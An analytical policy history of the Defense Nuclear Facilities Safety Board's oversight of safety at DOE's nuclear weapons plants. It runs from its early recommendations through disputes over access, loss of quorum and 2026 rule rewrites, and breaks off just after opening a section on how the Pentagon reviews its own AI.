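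Congress also put pressure on DOE. In 1989 Skaggs drafted an amendment to give the Board enforcement powers, so DOE had reason to show that the Board's advice was enough without them. The House Armed Services Committee alone held 15 hearings that year on the safety of the weapons complex. But congressional interest fell sharply after 1992, so pressure from Congress was a less dependable source of influence for the Board than its own expertise.

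The Board's engineers also often raised problems with DOE staff, who fixed them before the Board issued a recommendation. From the mid-1990s, the Board relied more on its power to demand reports. It issued 31 recommendations and 17 demands for reports before 1995, then 14 recommendations and 72 demands from 1995 to 2002. A demand can get a faster answer than a recommendation, which has to go through the whole timetable.

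### A small organisation

The Board had about $8.9 million to spend in fiscal year 1990. In 1988, GAO had estimated that making the production plants safe would cost at least $15 billion. That is roughly 1,700 times the Board's budget for the year, though DOE would spend it over many years.

More than half of the Board's first-year spending went to outside contracts because it struggled to hire staff. By December 1990 it had only ten permanent technical staff. Civil service pay rules made it hard to attract good engineers until November 1990, when Congress exempted the Board's technical staff. Most nuclear experts also had some connection to DOE or its contractors. The Board had to give up one consultant on the Hanford tanks because a DOE contractor also planned to use him.

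Congress originally capped the Board's staff at 100, raised the limit to 150 in 1991 and later cut it to 130, according to the U.S. Code. The Board oversees about 100 defence nuclear facilities, so it can employ at most about 1.3 people per facility, including its lawyers and administrators.

The Board partly made up for its small size by travelling. By June 1992 its staff had made 247 visits to Savannah River, Rocky Flats and Hanford, and its members had made 65. But an organisation of this size can only sample what goes on in the complex, so it depends on choosing the right problems to examine and on DOE's own inspectors to find most of the others.

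### Complaints about secrecy

Congress had created the Board partly to end the secrecy of the weapons complex, so some people were annoyed that the Board itself worked in private. In 1991 GAO reviewed its first year, mostly favourably, but complained that the Board conducted too much of its business with DOE through undocumented conversations and briefings. For example, after private discussions with the Board, DOE had changed how it checked whether the Savannah River reactors could survive an earthquake. GAO thought the change was needed, but worried that the public could not see why DOE had made it or tell whether the Board was staying independent of DOE.

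The Board agreed to keep better records but refused to deal with DOE more formally, because its members thought frank technical conversations solved problems faster. They were probably right, but informal fixes did not require the public answers from DOE that were supposed to give the Board its influence.

Two environmental groups, the Energy Research Foundation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued in 1990 to make the Board obey the federal laws on open meetings and public access to documents. The Board argued that these laws did not apply to it, and lost on appeal. It then wrote a rule allowing it to close meetings about recommendations, and the groups sued again. In 1992 the court ruled for the Board, pointing out that its statute required it to publish recommendations after the Secretary had received them, which implied that the earlier discussions could be private.

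Conway argued for privacy mainly on practical grounds. Under a strict reading of the open-meetings law, no more than two of the five members could discuss a problem together without advance public notice. Herbert Kouts, the physicist on the Board, told senators that when the members learned about hydrogen in the Hanford tanks, they met the same day and questioned DOE officials the next. They could not have done that if they had had to publish an agenda a week or two in advance.

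The Board was fairly open in other ways. By the end of 2007 it had held 96 public meetings and hearings, many of them near the plants, and it met privately with workers who were afraid to speak in public. When some attendees wanted to discuss whether the country needed more tritium at all, the Board told them that was a question for the president and the Secretary of Energy.

Later amendments gave the Board and DOE more privacy. The Secretary can now comment on a draft recommendation before the public knows about it, although the Board must publish the related correspondence with the final version. Since 2021, a quorum of members has also been able to discuss business in private if they take no votes and publish a summary within two working days.

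## What changed under the Board, and what did not

DOE accepted the Board's recommendations but was often slow to carry them out, so the results were mixed. Some of the worst hazards shrank, but others, most clearly at Los Alamos, remained two decades after the Board first complained about them.

Much of the evidence for the Board's successes comes from its own reports and from Offenhauer's history, which the Board commissioned. The most convincing cases are therefore those where DOE disagreed with the Board at first and then changed course.

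### Writing the rules down

In Recommendation 90-2 (March 1990), the Board asked DOE to list the safety standards that applied at its main plants, judge whether those standards were good enough, and find out whether the plants followed them.

This turned out to be a huge job. DOE's offices and contractors could submit 800 comments on a single revised order. More than a year later, DOE had assessed only two of its orders, and the Board called those assessments "quite superficial". The Board eventually sent its own technical director and general counsel to help DOE write an acceptable plan.

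By late 1999, though, DOE and its contractors had signed more than 100 authorisation agreements. Each sets safety conditions for running a facility and makes them contractually binding, so the contractor can no longer treat them as future goals. The agreements work much like NRC licences, except that DOE both grants them and wants the work done.

The weapons laboratories were the most reluctant. At a 1994 meeting about Los Alamos, Conway warned that experienced staff were retiring early and that their replacements would need written procedures to make up for the know-how they lacked.

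### Leftover plutonium

When the production lines stopped, DOE expected to restart them soon, so workers left the plutonium more or less where it was. Five years later, about 20,000 kilograms of it was still in pipes, tanks and makeshift packaging. Davis Hurt, a Board engineer, told the members in 1995 that plastic wrapping was breaking down and giving off hydrogen. One drum had exploded and contaminated two workers. In another case, an operator had drained plutonium solution into bottles and stood them side by side. With a little more solution, he could have caused a criticality accident, a chain reaction whose burst of radiation can kill anyone nearby.

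In May 1994 the Board recommended that DOE make the most dangerous material safe within two or three years, and store all its plutonium metal and oxide properly within about eight. According to Hurt, DOE did not at first agree that all these problems were severe or urgent. By January 2000 it had dealt with most of the immediate hazards. It had separated plutonium from plastic, solidified some of the solutions, and moved material into stronger containers. This is probably the Board's best claim to have prevented accidents, because the Board made DOE act sooner on a danger that DOE had underrated.

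Dealing with old reactor fuel took longer. About 2,100 tonnes of it was corroding in pools of water, some of them at Hanford, a few hundred yards from the Columbia River. DOE planned to empty the Hanford pools between 1997 and 1999. The trade reporter Kenneth Fletcher later listed removing the sludge from those pools among DOE's unfinished commitments, and noted that a legal cleanup agreement also required it.

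### Taking weapons apart

After the Cold War, DOE had about 20,000 nuclear weapons to dismantle and planned to dismantle 2,000 a year. Most of this work happened at Pantex. The Board found that technicians there had too much freedom to improvise when a step went wrong. Pantex staff also sometimes changed the procedures without asking the laboratories that had designed the weapons.

The Board wanted the designers to help write the procedures for each type of weapon before anyone opened one. It was first told that Pantex would call the designers if it ran into a problem. Conway pointed out that the technicians might not know they had a problem until it was too late. DOE relented, and the designers took part from the start.

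The Board also put two permanent representatives at Pantex, its first at any site, and persuaded DOE to record what retiring weapons specialists knew.

### Integrated Safety Management

The Board's most ambitious idea was Integrated Safety Management, which it recommended in 1995 and DOE adopted the next year. DOE had separate programmes to protect workers, the public and the environment, and separate rules for nuclear and chemical hazards. The new system combined them and made safety part of planning each job.

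Suppose a crew has to replace a leaking valve in a plutonium building. The system has five steps:

- Define the job, including which valve and which pipes.
- Identify all the hazards, such as plutonium, solvents and a high ladder.
- Choose controls for them, such as draining the pipe and wearing respirators.
- Do the work within those controls, and stop if something unexpected turns up.
- Record what went wrong so that the next crew can do better.

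The managers in charge of the work are responsible for its safety, and can't leave it to a separate safety office.

Energy Secretary Bill Richardson wanted every facility in the complex to use the system by September 2000. It is hard to say how much difference it made. The steps are sensible but general, so a contractor can write them into a manual without changing much about how the work is done. In 2004 the Board complained that the system was failing to control work at Hanford's waste tanks, after a series of near misses and an incident in which a worker received an unexpected radiation dose. By January 2006 DOE had promised the Board that it would revitalise the system.

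A. J. Eggenberger, who succeeded Conway as chairman, told Congress in 2009 that shortcomings at the plants could "almost always" be related to a failure to apply the system. That makes the system very hard to test, because every accident then counts as evidence of bad implementation rather than of a flaw in the system itself.

### New buildings

Fixing a safety flaw costs much less during design than after construction has begun. In 2002 DOE began building a plant at Hanford to turn tank waste into glass, before it had finished the design. The Board's engineers thought DOE had underestimated how hard an earthquake could shake the site. The two sides argued for more than two years, sometimes in technical meetings that lasted days. In March 2005 DOE suspended part of the construction to strengthen the earthquake standard.

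The Board had similar worries about a planned plutonium research building at Los Alamos. In late 2008 Congress gave the Board something close to a regulator's veto over that one building by limiting the project's funding until both the Board and NNSA certified that they had resolved the Board's design concerns.

These disputes led DOE to issue a standard in March 2008 that brings safety into the earliest stages of design.

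### Accepted but not finished

In its fifth annual report, the Board wrote that it had little trouble getting Secretaries to accept its recommendations, but that the difficulty was "subsequent inaction". This pattern changed little in later years.

The 1995 recommendation behind Integrated Safety Management stayed open for eleven years. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2006) closed it, DOE was still working out how to reinvigorate the system. A 2004 recommendation on overseeing high-hazard work took ten years to close, and ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014) reported that the Board had not fully verified one part of it.

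More recent recommendations have moved a little faster. According to a Department of Energy (2026) report to Congress, the Board closed a 2019 recommendation on hazards at Pantex in January 2025. A 2020 recommendation on nuclear safety rules was still open in September 2025, with several deliverables late. DOE also told the Board in 2025 that it had no department-wide schedule for moving older facilities from a 1994 safety-analysis standard to its 2014 replacement. It considers the older standard acceptable and decides case by case whether to move a facility to the new one.

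The Board mostly blamed the delays on DOE's shortage of competent technical staff, which it described in its early annual reports as the most important safety problem in the complex. In August 2022 it still listed staffing among four weaknesses in DOE's safety oversight. DOE formed a working group, according to its *Report on DOE's, Including NNSA's, Evaluation of Federal Safety Oversight Processes* (2023).

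### Los Alamos stops work

On 27 June 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused work in its plutonium building because of worries about criticality safety. Nobody had been hurt, but the problems went back at least eight years.

This history comes from a staff report that the Board's chairman sent to the Secretary of Energy in July 2013 (Winokur, 2013). In 2005 NNSA found that the laboratory still relied on expert judgement for criticality safety and did not meet DOE's requirements. The contractor drew up an improvement plan but never finished it. In 2007, after the Board's staff raised concerns, the contractor discovered that its own storage limits for the vault could have allowed a chain reaction. In 2011 workers broke the rules by gathering eight plutonium rods to photograph them.

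Then the experts left, and by mid-2013 the laboratory had two full-time criticality analysts, two part-timers and three part-time subcontractors, though it had calculated that it needed 17. About a quarter of the building's operations with nuclear material lacked a proper criticality evaluation, and workers relied on posted signs rather than written procedures. Conway had warned of much the same problems in 1994.

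During a three-day visit in May 2013, the Board's staff found a container of nuclear material in part of a workstation where none was allowed. The laboratory evacuated the room, but several workers and managers argued afterwards that it shouldn't count as a violation.

It is unclear how much the Board had to do with the pause. NNSA attributed it to "shared laboratory and federal concerns". NW&M Monitor's *Los Alamos Pauses Plutonium Work at PF-4 Amid Concerns* noted that it came a week after Winokur had written to the new Secretary, though that letter was mainly about earthquakes. An industry official told the newsletter that little work was under way in the building at the time, so stopping disrupted little. Jacobson (2014) reported in *A Year After Pausing Plutonium Operations, Two-Thirds of Los Alamos PF-4 Work* that only about two-thirds of the work had resumed a year after the pause.

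DOE's own reviewers had also found most of these problems, in 2005 and again in 2012. The laboratory's safety programme called stopping work "the only safe course of action" if procedures or controls were inadequate. Yet for eight years neither DOE nor the Board got the laboratory to follow this rule. Of the two, only DOE could have ordered a halt.

### A fire and a burst drum

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico buries plutonium-contaminated waste in a salt mine. On 5 February 2014 a 29-year-old truck caught fire in the mine. All 86 workers got out, but six went to hospital with smoke inhalation, according to the Department of Energy's *Operating Experience Summary* (2014).

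The Board had given DOE ample warning of the accident at WIPP. In June 2011 Winokur wrote to DOE that its fire analysis covered the surface buildings well but not the mine, where the Board's staff had seen wooden spools and plastic-covered cable along a tunnel wall. His letter was one of four since 2010 about fire protection, maintenance, work planning or electrical safety at WIPP. DOE made some improvements but left several of the underground fire risks out of its analysis. After the accident, Winokur told New Mexico's senators that it had been preventable.

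Nine days after the fire, a waste drum burst and released plutonium and americium. Workers at Los Alamos had packed it with nitrate salts and a wheat-based cat litter, which reacted and overheated. Twenty-one workers had low-level contamination, according to East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump*. WIPP did not bury waste again until 2017.

An air monitor in the mine detected the release and switched the ventilation to filters. No such monitor had been working for six days after the truck fire, and Winokur estimated that if the drum had burst three days earlier, the release above ground would have been "orders of magnitude larger".

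None of the Board's four letters was about the contents of the drums. Winokur (2012) had criticised the safety analysis for the waste storage area at Los Alamos, and NNSA counted eight separate concerns in its reply. The Board had also urged DOE in 2007 to find a way to ship the most radioactive drums off the site quickly, or else make the storage safer. After a wildfire threatened the laboratory in 2011, DOE promised New Mexico that it would remove the waste stored above ground by June 2014. Both responses were reasonable, but a deadline for reducing one risk can make people careless about another.

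That September the Board recommended better emergency planning across the complex. DOE accepted the recommendation but said carrying it out would take longer than the year the law allows, as Jacobson and Fletcher (2014) reported in *DOE Accepts DNFSB Recommendation on Emergency Response, But Implementation Will Take Longer*. In April 2018 another chemical reaction caused a release from waste drums, this time in Idaho. Dunlevy, Plaue and colleagues (2020), in *Potential Energetic Chemical Reaction Events Involving Transuranic Waste at Los Alamos*, then examined for the Board whether the same thing could happen at Los Alamos, which had packed the WIPP drum.

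### How much credit the Board deserves

The weapons complex is much safer for its neighbours than it was in the 1950s, but the Board is only one of the reasons. Production largely stopped by about 1992, which removed the risk of a meltdown at the reactors that had shut down. Environmental regulators already had power over hazardous waste, and DOE had begun to reform itself under Herrington and Watkins.

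Joseph DiNunno, who joined the Board in 1992, made part of this argument himself. He said that DOE regulated itself "only in a limited area of nuclear materials", because other agencies already covered toxic waste and some radioactive releases. He was arguing that DOE needed no further regulation, but if he was right about the other agencies' role, they deserve much of the credit for the cleaner air and water.

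The end of production helps the Board's case in one respect. It stopped the routine releases, but it also left unstable plutonium in ageing buildings and sent workers into places not designed for people to enter. Conway argued that some sites were more dangerous shut down than operating. DOE was slow to recognise the danger, and the Board pushed it to act.

Accident statistics don't establish whether the Board made the weapons complex safer. Most workplace injuries are falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with the Board's work, and serious nuclear accidents are too rare to show a trend. Counts of smaller violations depend on how hard people look. The Los Alamos plutonium building had 16 criticality safety violations in 2011, 15 in 2012 and 15 in the first half of 2013. The Board's staff suspected that the effects of earlier training were wearing off, but closer inspection could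 also explain the increase.

A comparison with DOE sites outside the Board's remit would be better in principle, but the civilian science laboratories, the obvious choice, have no weapons plants and far less plutonium. Naval Reactors, which the Board does not oversee, has a better record than the weapons complex, but its record was already better in 1988.

The Board's influence is easiest to see in particular decisions, such as those about the designers at Pantex, the storage limits in the Los Alamos vault and the earthquake standard at Hanford. Its effect on DOE's general competence, which the Board thought mattered most, is much harder to see.

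### Cost, delay and trivia

Some members of Congress concluded in 2006 that slow resolution of safety disputes was the main cause of delays and overspending at Hanford's waste-glass plant. The Board replied that it had warned DOE about building the plant before finishing its design. Budget cuts also delayed the project. In 2002 DOE expected construction to take about 15 years, but the plant did not get the state's permission to process radioactive waste until 2025.

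Delay also creates safety risks. The new building at Los Alamos was supposed to replace one about fifty years old that the Board considered dangerously weak in an earthquake, so each year of argument over the new design meant another year of using the old building. The Board's answer was to raise problems earlier, which seems right.

The Board itself is cheap. It cost about $17 million a year in the late 1990s, not counting the cost of the work it creates for DOE. In fiscal year 2025, DOE gave it more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests.

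Critics also complain that the Board bothers DOE with trivia, and they can find some examples in its staff reports. The 2013 report on Los Alamos, for instance, cites formatting errors on safety signs. These errors may seem trivial, as the wooden spools at WIPP must have, but workers at Los Alamos were using the signs instead of written procedures, so a confusing sign could have led someone to put too much plutonium in one place.

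### The push for a real regulator

Other critics thought the Board too weak. In January 1995 Hazel O'Leary, then Secretary of Energy, set up a committee under John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman. That December the committee recommended that outside agencies regulate essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. It blamed many of the department's problems on an "inherent conflict of interest", and thought the public would not trust DOE as long as it regulated itself. The committee said the regulator could be either the NRC or a larger Board with new powers.

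DiNunno sat on the committee and dissented. He thought DOE needed technical solutions, such as stabilising its waste, and would get lawsuits instead. Conway told Congress that the NRC would need 1,100 to 1,600 extra staff and $150 million to $200 million a year, about ten times what the Board cost. He also asked why one set of government employees should check that another was enforcing the rules on contractors, but that would be an equally good argument for abolishing the Board.

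O'Leary nevertheless decided in December 1996 that the NRC should take over within ten years. Her successor, Federico Peña, preferred to test NRC regulation first, beginning at Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory in California. GAO objected that the trials would reveal little about the places that worried people, because the trial sites included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated facilities. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had helped design the Board, feared that lawyers and judges would interfere with the weapons programme. A final bill in 2000 would have abolished the Board and made its staff available to the NRC, but supporters had given up by the end of that year.

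Supporters of external regulation lost mainly because of cost and fears for the weapons programme, and nobody really answered their argument about conflict of interest. Later events at Los Alamos gave evidence for both sides. The Board was right that the laboratory lacked qualified people, but a regulator with the power to suspend a licence might not have let the laboratory work for eight years without fixing the problem.

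### The chairman who wanted to close the Board

The next serious threat to the Board came from its own chairman, Sean Sullivan. In June 2017 he wrote privately to the White House budget director, proposing to abolish or shrink the Board. He argued that it was a relic of the Cold War and that DOE could now oversee its own safety. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, revealed the letter that October.

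The recent evidence was against him. Four years earlier the Board's staff had found that federal overseers at Los Alamos had let known problems persist, and DOE's own investigators had criticised federal staff as well as contractors after the drum burst at WIPP. He had a better case that the Board was not working well. Reviews in 2018 described a dysfunctional culture and declining effectiveness, although GAO found in 2025 that the Board had fully carried out 36 of the 41 improvements outside reviewers had recommended.

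Sullivan resigned in early 2018, and Congress kept the Board.

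## How an advisory board loses its force

After Sullivan left, Congress strengthened the Board's legal rights, and on paper it now has better access to the weapons complex than it had under Conway. Yet by late 2026, although its statute had not been repealed, the Board had one member out of five, could no longer issue recommendations, and could not see many of the safety rules that DOE was rewriting.

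### Order 140.1

From 1996, DOE staff dealt with the Board according to a manual the two agencies had worked out together. DOE came to think the manual gave the Board too much power. For example, it let the Board reject DOE's plans for carrying out recommendations, a power the law does not mention. In April 2017, the directors of DOE's laboratories complained that the Board had become the "de facto regulator" of all the department's operations, including work unrelated to national security.

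DOE showed the Board's chairman a draft replacement, Order 140.1, on 26 April 2018 and issued it 18 days later. GAO reviewed the order in 2020 and found several restrictions that had no basis in the law. The law entitled the Board to whatever access "the Board considers necessary", but the order left those words out, so DOE would decide what access was necessary. The order let DOE withhold drafts and close the meetings where officials discussed them. It did not apply to facilities where an accident would seriously affect only people close by. It also defined the public as people outside the site boundary, which excluded the plants' workers from the Board's remit.

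The order's effects were clearest at Pantex. For about 25 years the Board's staff had sat in on meetings where NNSA's experts debated whether a procedure for handling a nuclear explosive was safe. In 2018 NNSA shut them out because the meetings were "deliberative". The staff could still read the conclusions, but they would have learned more from hearing which experts disagreed and why.

Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary of energy, told a Board hearing that the old manual had blurred the line between DOE, which owns and regulates the plants, and its outside advisers. The manual did overstate the Board's powers, but GAO found that DOE had given no reasoned explanation for dropping practices it had followed for decades. For example, DOE had accepted at least seven recommendations on worker safety without questioning the Board's right to make them.

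Congress sided with the Board. In December 2019 it amended the law to require "prompt and unfettered" access, include workers in the Board's safety remit, and confirm that the Board may see deliberative information. In June 2020, 25 months into the dispute, DOE issued a new order, 140.1A, without the provisions the Board had objected to.

GAO noticed one remaining weakness, which was that the Secretary can refuse information to a person who does not need it for their duties. The Board thought this applied only to individuals, such as an engineer curious about somebody else's project, but some DOE lawyers suggested that it might apply more broadly. GAO recommended a written agreement, and the Board and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. A supplement that June covered routine access to things like site databases and safety meetings.

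### The memo of March 2026

The next dispute began in 2025, when the Board's staff wanted to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, where NNSA plans experiments on nuclear materials that stop short of a nuclear explosion. NNSA was considering exempting the laboratory from requirements for worker fire safety and automatic fire suppression, although its own expert analysis had found no technical justification. The staff tried for five months to get a meeting. During that time, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption, according to January testimony to Congress by Patricia Lee, who was by then the Board's only member (Lee, 2026).

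Lee also reported that the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, had not formally denied the Board anything. The law requires both agencies to report refusals to Congress, but leaving a request unanswered does not quite count as a refusal. The Board later began calling long silences "constructive denials" and reporting them as well.

Early in 2026, NNSA started withdrawing access that the Board's staff had had for years. It barred them from its regular safety call with the sites, stopped sending them reports from the Nevada National Security Site, and cut off their access to databases there. The Board has no resident inspectors in Nevada, so it depends on this information more there than at Pantex or Los Alamos.

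On 10 March, senior officials from NNSA and DOE's cleanup office sent a memo to the managers of the field offices. If a request from the Board seemed to fall outside its authority, staff were to provide nothing until headquarters and the lawyers had reviewed it. They were not to give the Board drafts of safety standards. The memo would override any conflicting DOE orders until DOE rewrote them. The internal memo thus partly overrode Order 140.1A, which DOE had written to comply with the 2019 law.

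The day after the memo was dated, NNSA suspended its help with the Board's safety review of electrical testers at Pantex. Technicians there use the testers on nuclear explosives while assembling, taking apart or refurbishing them. A faulty tester could send stray current into the weapon, and the plant also relies on the testers to show that some of the weapon's safety components work. The Board's staff had asked for 33 documents, 13 of them from the weapons laboratory Sandia, and had held discussions at Pantex and with Sandia. NNSA said it needed to determine whether the Board had jurisdiction over the subject, but it had not given an answer four months later.

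DNFSB (2026) set out its objections to the memo in a letter to Wright on 29 April and asked for a reply within 30 days. None came. On 10 July, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history", and listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly refused since January:

| What the Board wanted | When NNSA refused | NNSA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| To listen to NNSA's regular safety call with its sites | January | The call was for NNSA staff and contractors only |
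| Managers' reports from the Nevada site | January, with redacted copies later | Parts concerned facilities outside the Board's remit |
| The schedule for safety analyses in Nevada | By March, with a redacted copy later | Parts concerned facilities outside the Board's remit |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 | March and April | They were deliberative or "pre-decisional" |
| To observe planning meetings on infrastructure upgrades | May and June | They were pre-decisional and largely about other kinds of facility |
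| Technical reviews supporting two safety exemptions at Pantex | June | They were for internal purposes |
| To observe meetings on the Nevada experiments | June | An unexplained "internal review" |
| The half-yearly schedule of those experiments | June | It went beyond the Board's mission |

The planning meetings probably did include a lot about ordinary buildings, but the Pantex exemptions are harder to defend. NNSA permanently excused two projects from requirements in DOE's basic nuclear safety rule, then refused to show the Board the technical reviews behind the decision.

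The dispute was still going on in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the restrictions in Nevada.

### Who is right about access

DOE's legal case is mainly about jurisdiction. The Board has no authority over civilian or non-nuclear facilities, or over the safety of the weapons themselves, and the memo said, without giving examples, that the Board's staff had sometimes overreached. The Board replied that the law lets it judge what access it needs, apart from the narrow grounds for refusing access to individuals.

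The law's wording mostly favours the Board. The Board can demand only what it needs for "its responsibilities", and the law does not specify who decides where those end. DOE is surely entitled to object if the Board asks about an office block. But the memo relied on a sentence that excludes weapons safety from the Board's functions and ignored the next one, which entitles the Board to any weapons information it needs for its other work. The testers at Pantex seem to be the sort of case Congress had in mind, because an accident with one could endanger people in the building.

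DOE's other argument is that officials need to deliberate in private. This worry is reasonable, since people may stop writing down their doubts if outsiders will read them. But Congress had already addressed it in the 2019 amendments, which forbid the Board to publish deliberative information. That ban suggests the Board has a right to see the information, and DOE had accepted this reading in Order 140.1A. The memo also invoked executive privilege, which might be a stronger argument, but it did not explain why the privilege would cover a weekly report from Y-12.

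The Board's acting general counsel raised most of these points with the lawyers at DOE and NNSA on 18 March and asked for a meeting. They had not replied by 29 April. DOE also did not immediately comment for ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026). The Board is right about the statute, but that has not helped it much, because its main remedy is to report the problem to Congress twice a year.

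### Down to one member

The Board lost its quorum for the first time under President Biden, according to Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*. Lee's arrival in September 2024, listed in DNFSB's *Press Releases*, restored it until the chair, Joyce Connery, retired at the end of January 2025. That left Lee and Thomas Summers, who became acting chairman. Summers left when his term ended that October. Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*.

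Under both presidents, members' terms ran out or they retired, and the White House did not replace them in time, so neither president had to fire anyone. The 2019 amendments greatly improved the Board's access but made its membership more fragile. Members may now stay past their terms only to preserve a quorum, and Summers had to leave because, as ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38* pointed out, the Board no longer had one. The exception does not apply once the Board has fallen below three members, which is when it most needs people to stay.

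Filling a seat on the Board takes a long time even when a White House is trying. Summers told ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) that he and Lee had each waited about two years between the first call from the White House and Senate confirmation. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Board sent the White House a list of possible nominees. In the autumn of 2025 the White House said it was interviewing candidates, but in November 2026 the Arms Control Association complained that the White House still had not nominated the required number. At the pace Summers described, someone who got a first call in October 2025 would join the Board around when Lee's term ends.

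The chair's temporary power to act without a quorum lasted only a year and ran out early in 2026. In a report quoted by Malone, GAO had warned that after that year the Board could offer DOE "only nonbinding advice". DOE could already reject any of the Board's advice, but the Board has now lost the power to make the Secretary accept or reject it in public, by a deadline and with reasons. The Board's latest recommendation, on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, dates from January 2024.

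Before leaving, Summers delegated some of the chairman's powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from DOE. The Board told Wright about this in a letter the day before Summers's term ended, and enclosed a list of overdue answers (DNFSB, 2025). Some DOE career officials have since argued that they need not respond to certain requests because the Board has no quorum.

This argument is weak on access, because the law requires the Secretary to cooperate fully with the Board and does not make this depend on a quorum. The argument is stronger for reports, because the demands for them now rest on powers delegated by a chairman who has left. The March memo did not mention the quorum, which suggests that DOE's leaders were not relying on the argument.

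The Department of Energy now responds less often to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's demands for reports. The Department counted 13 completed responses in fiscal year 2025, and the Board counted three in the first half of 2026.

### Project Velocity

DOE is meanwhile rewriting many of the rules that the Board is supposed to review. Under Project Velocity, it is going through roughly 80 internal orders to speed up weapons work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026). Mark Davis, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told the county council that the aim was to deliver what the country needs "more efficiently and effectively" and at a reasonable cost. The Arms Control Association thinks the purpose is to weaken safety rules and oversight.

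It is hard to tell who is right, because Davis did not say which orders were under review and DOE has not shown the Board the drafts. Some of the 80 may well be tedious procurement rules. The Board itself complained in 2020 that DOE's nuclear safety requirements were ambiguous, so it did not object in principle to rewriting them.

But some of the documents DOE has withheld clearly concern safety. One is a memo from the Secretary with a title that refers to eliminating "ALARA" from all of DOE's directives and regulations. ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable", is the principle that an employer should keep reducing workers' radiation doses where it reasonably can, even below the legal limit. DOE has also withheld the draft changes to its radiation protection rule and a plan to speed up production of plutonium cores. The plan's charter mentioned reducing requirements for safety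 analysis and re-evaluating the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions.

DOE used to circulate draft orders through a system where its own safety experts and the Board could comment. It has stopped using that system, so it may be losing internal criticism too. In March the Board told Wright that it could not work out which standards to review that year.

The March memo said the Board could review only standards that currently apply. A reviewer can still criticise a rule after it takes effect, but by then officials have defended it to their superiors and contractors have begun to follow it. In December 2025 the Board's staff asked DOE for a list of regulations it was considering letting expire. DOE did not send one, and the request became pointless in May 2026, when DOE issued a final rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations. The loss of access has been more damaging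 because the Board has also lost too many members to form a quorum, which it needs to answer a bad rule with a formal recommendation.

DOE has been much slower to tighten its rules. In response to the Board's 2020 recommendation, experts from DOE, industry and the Board helped draft an order clarifying how facilities should analyse their hazards. DOE was supposed to issue it by December 2024. In May 2025 it told the Board it could not give a date until it better understood the changes under way in the department, and it had still not issued the order by July 2026.

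### A recommendation refused

DOE rejected the Board's Recommendation 2019-2, on the tritium facilities at Savannah River. The Board worried that a serious accident there, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose people working nearby to large doses of tritium. No Secretary had rejected a recommendation in the Board's first twenty years.

This refusal was legal, and in some ways it was the least worrying event for the Board in this period. Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, told Malone that rejecting a recommendation, even because of its cost, is "an acceptable approach". The system depends on the Secretary taking responsibility for a decision and defending it publicly, after which Congress can disagree.

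In October 2023 the Board resorted to its power to demand reports, and asked DOE for a yearly account of its progress in making the tritium facilities safer. DOE missed the 4 April deadline for the 2026 report without explanation, and still had not delivered it by July. Meanwhile, work at Savannah River has been speeding up. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, NNSA's administrator (Williams, 2026) boasted of a record 13 tritium extractions in nine months, compared with the previous record of eight in a year. The Board lacks an up-to-date account of the safety work during this speedup, although the speedup does not prove that the facilities are more dangerous.

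### The case for speed

Williams told Congress in April that NNSA would now focus on producing weapons, after decades of mainly maintaining them. He wants Los Alamos to make at least 100 plutonium cores by the end of 2028. He argued that the United States faces two major nuclear rivals for the first time, and that China could have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If he is right about the danger, a slow weapons programme could be much worse for the public than a slightly less careful one.

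Delay is a safety problem too. Y-12 still processes lithium in Second World War buildings, which Williams says pose risks to workers. Bawden noted that the Board's recommendations can slow work, upset DOE's budgets and cost contractors their bonuses.

These are good arguments for rejecting some of the Board's advice, but much weaker arguments for keeping it uninformed. The Board cannot stop production, and DOE can overrule it whenever the stockpile comes first. Shutting the Board out mainly saves DOE the effort of answering questions, and may not save much time overall. DOE used to consult the Board's staff when writing plans for dealing with hazards, but after Order 140.1 it wrote its plan for Pantex without them. The plan did not address the Board's concerns, and after a public meeting in December 2019 DOE agreed to write another. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that consulting the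 staff earlier would have saved work.

Accidents cause delays too, as they did at WIPP, where the Board had warned DOE about the fire risk.

### What the staff can still do

The Board still has a staff of about 110, some of whom are stationed at five of the ten sites. It publishes weekly reports on those sites and monthly reports on the others. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (October 2026) covered one of these reports, which described two narrowly avoided accidents.

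The Board also reports hazards to Congress. In June 2026 a fire broke out at Los Alamos in a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. The Board said it was the fourth preventable glove box fire there since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most of the building's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require. In an October 2025 review, the Board had criticised DOE for putting new production capabilities ahead of safety upgrades in the same building, including glove box improvements that had been delayed.

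Bawden told Malone in 2025 that GAO had seen no evidence of safety getting worse since the Board lost its quorum. That is mildly reassuring, but the period was only about nine months and ended before the Board's power to issue recommendations ran out and before most of the refusals of access. Many of the hazards in the weapons complex took years to become apparent. The staff can still report the hazards they see, but a staff report, unlike a recommendation, does not oblige the Secretary to reply.

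## How the Pentagon reviews its own AI

Military AI has no equivalent of the Board. The Pentagon checks its own systems. Its rules are fairly demanding on paper for weapons that choose their own targets, but much weaker for software, such as Maven, that recommends targets to people.

### From purchase to use

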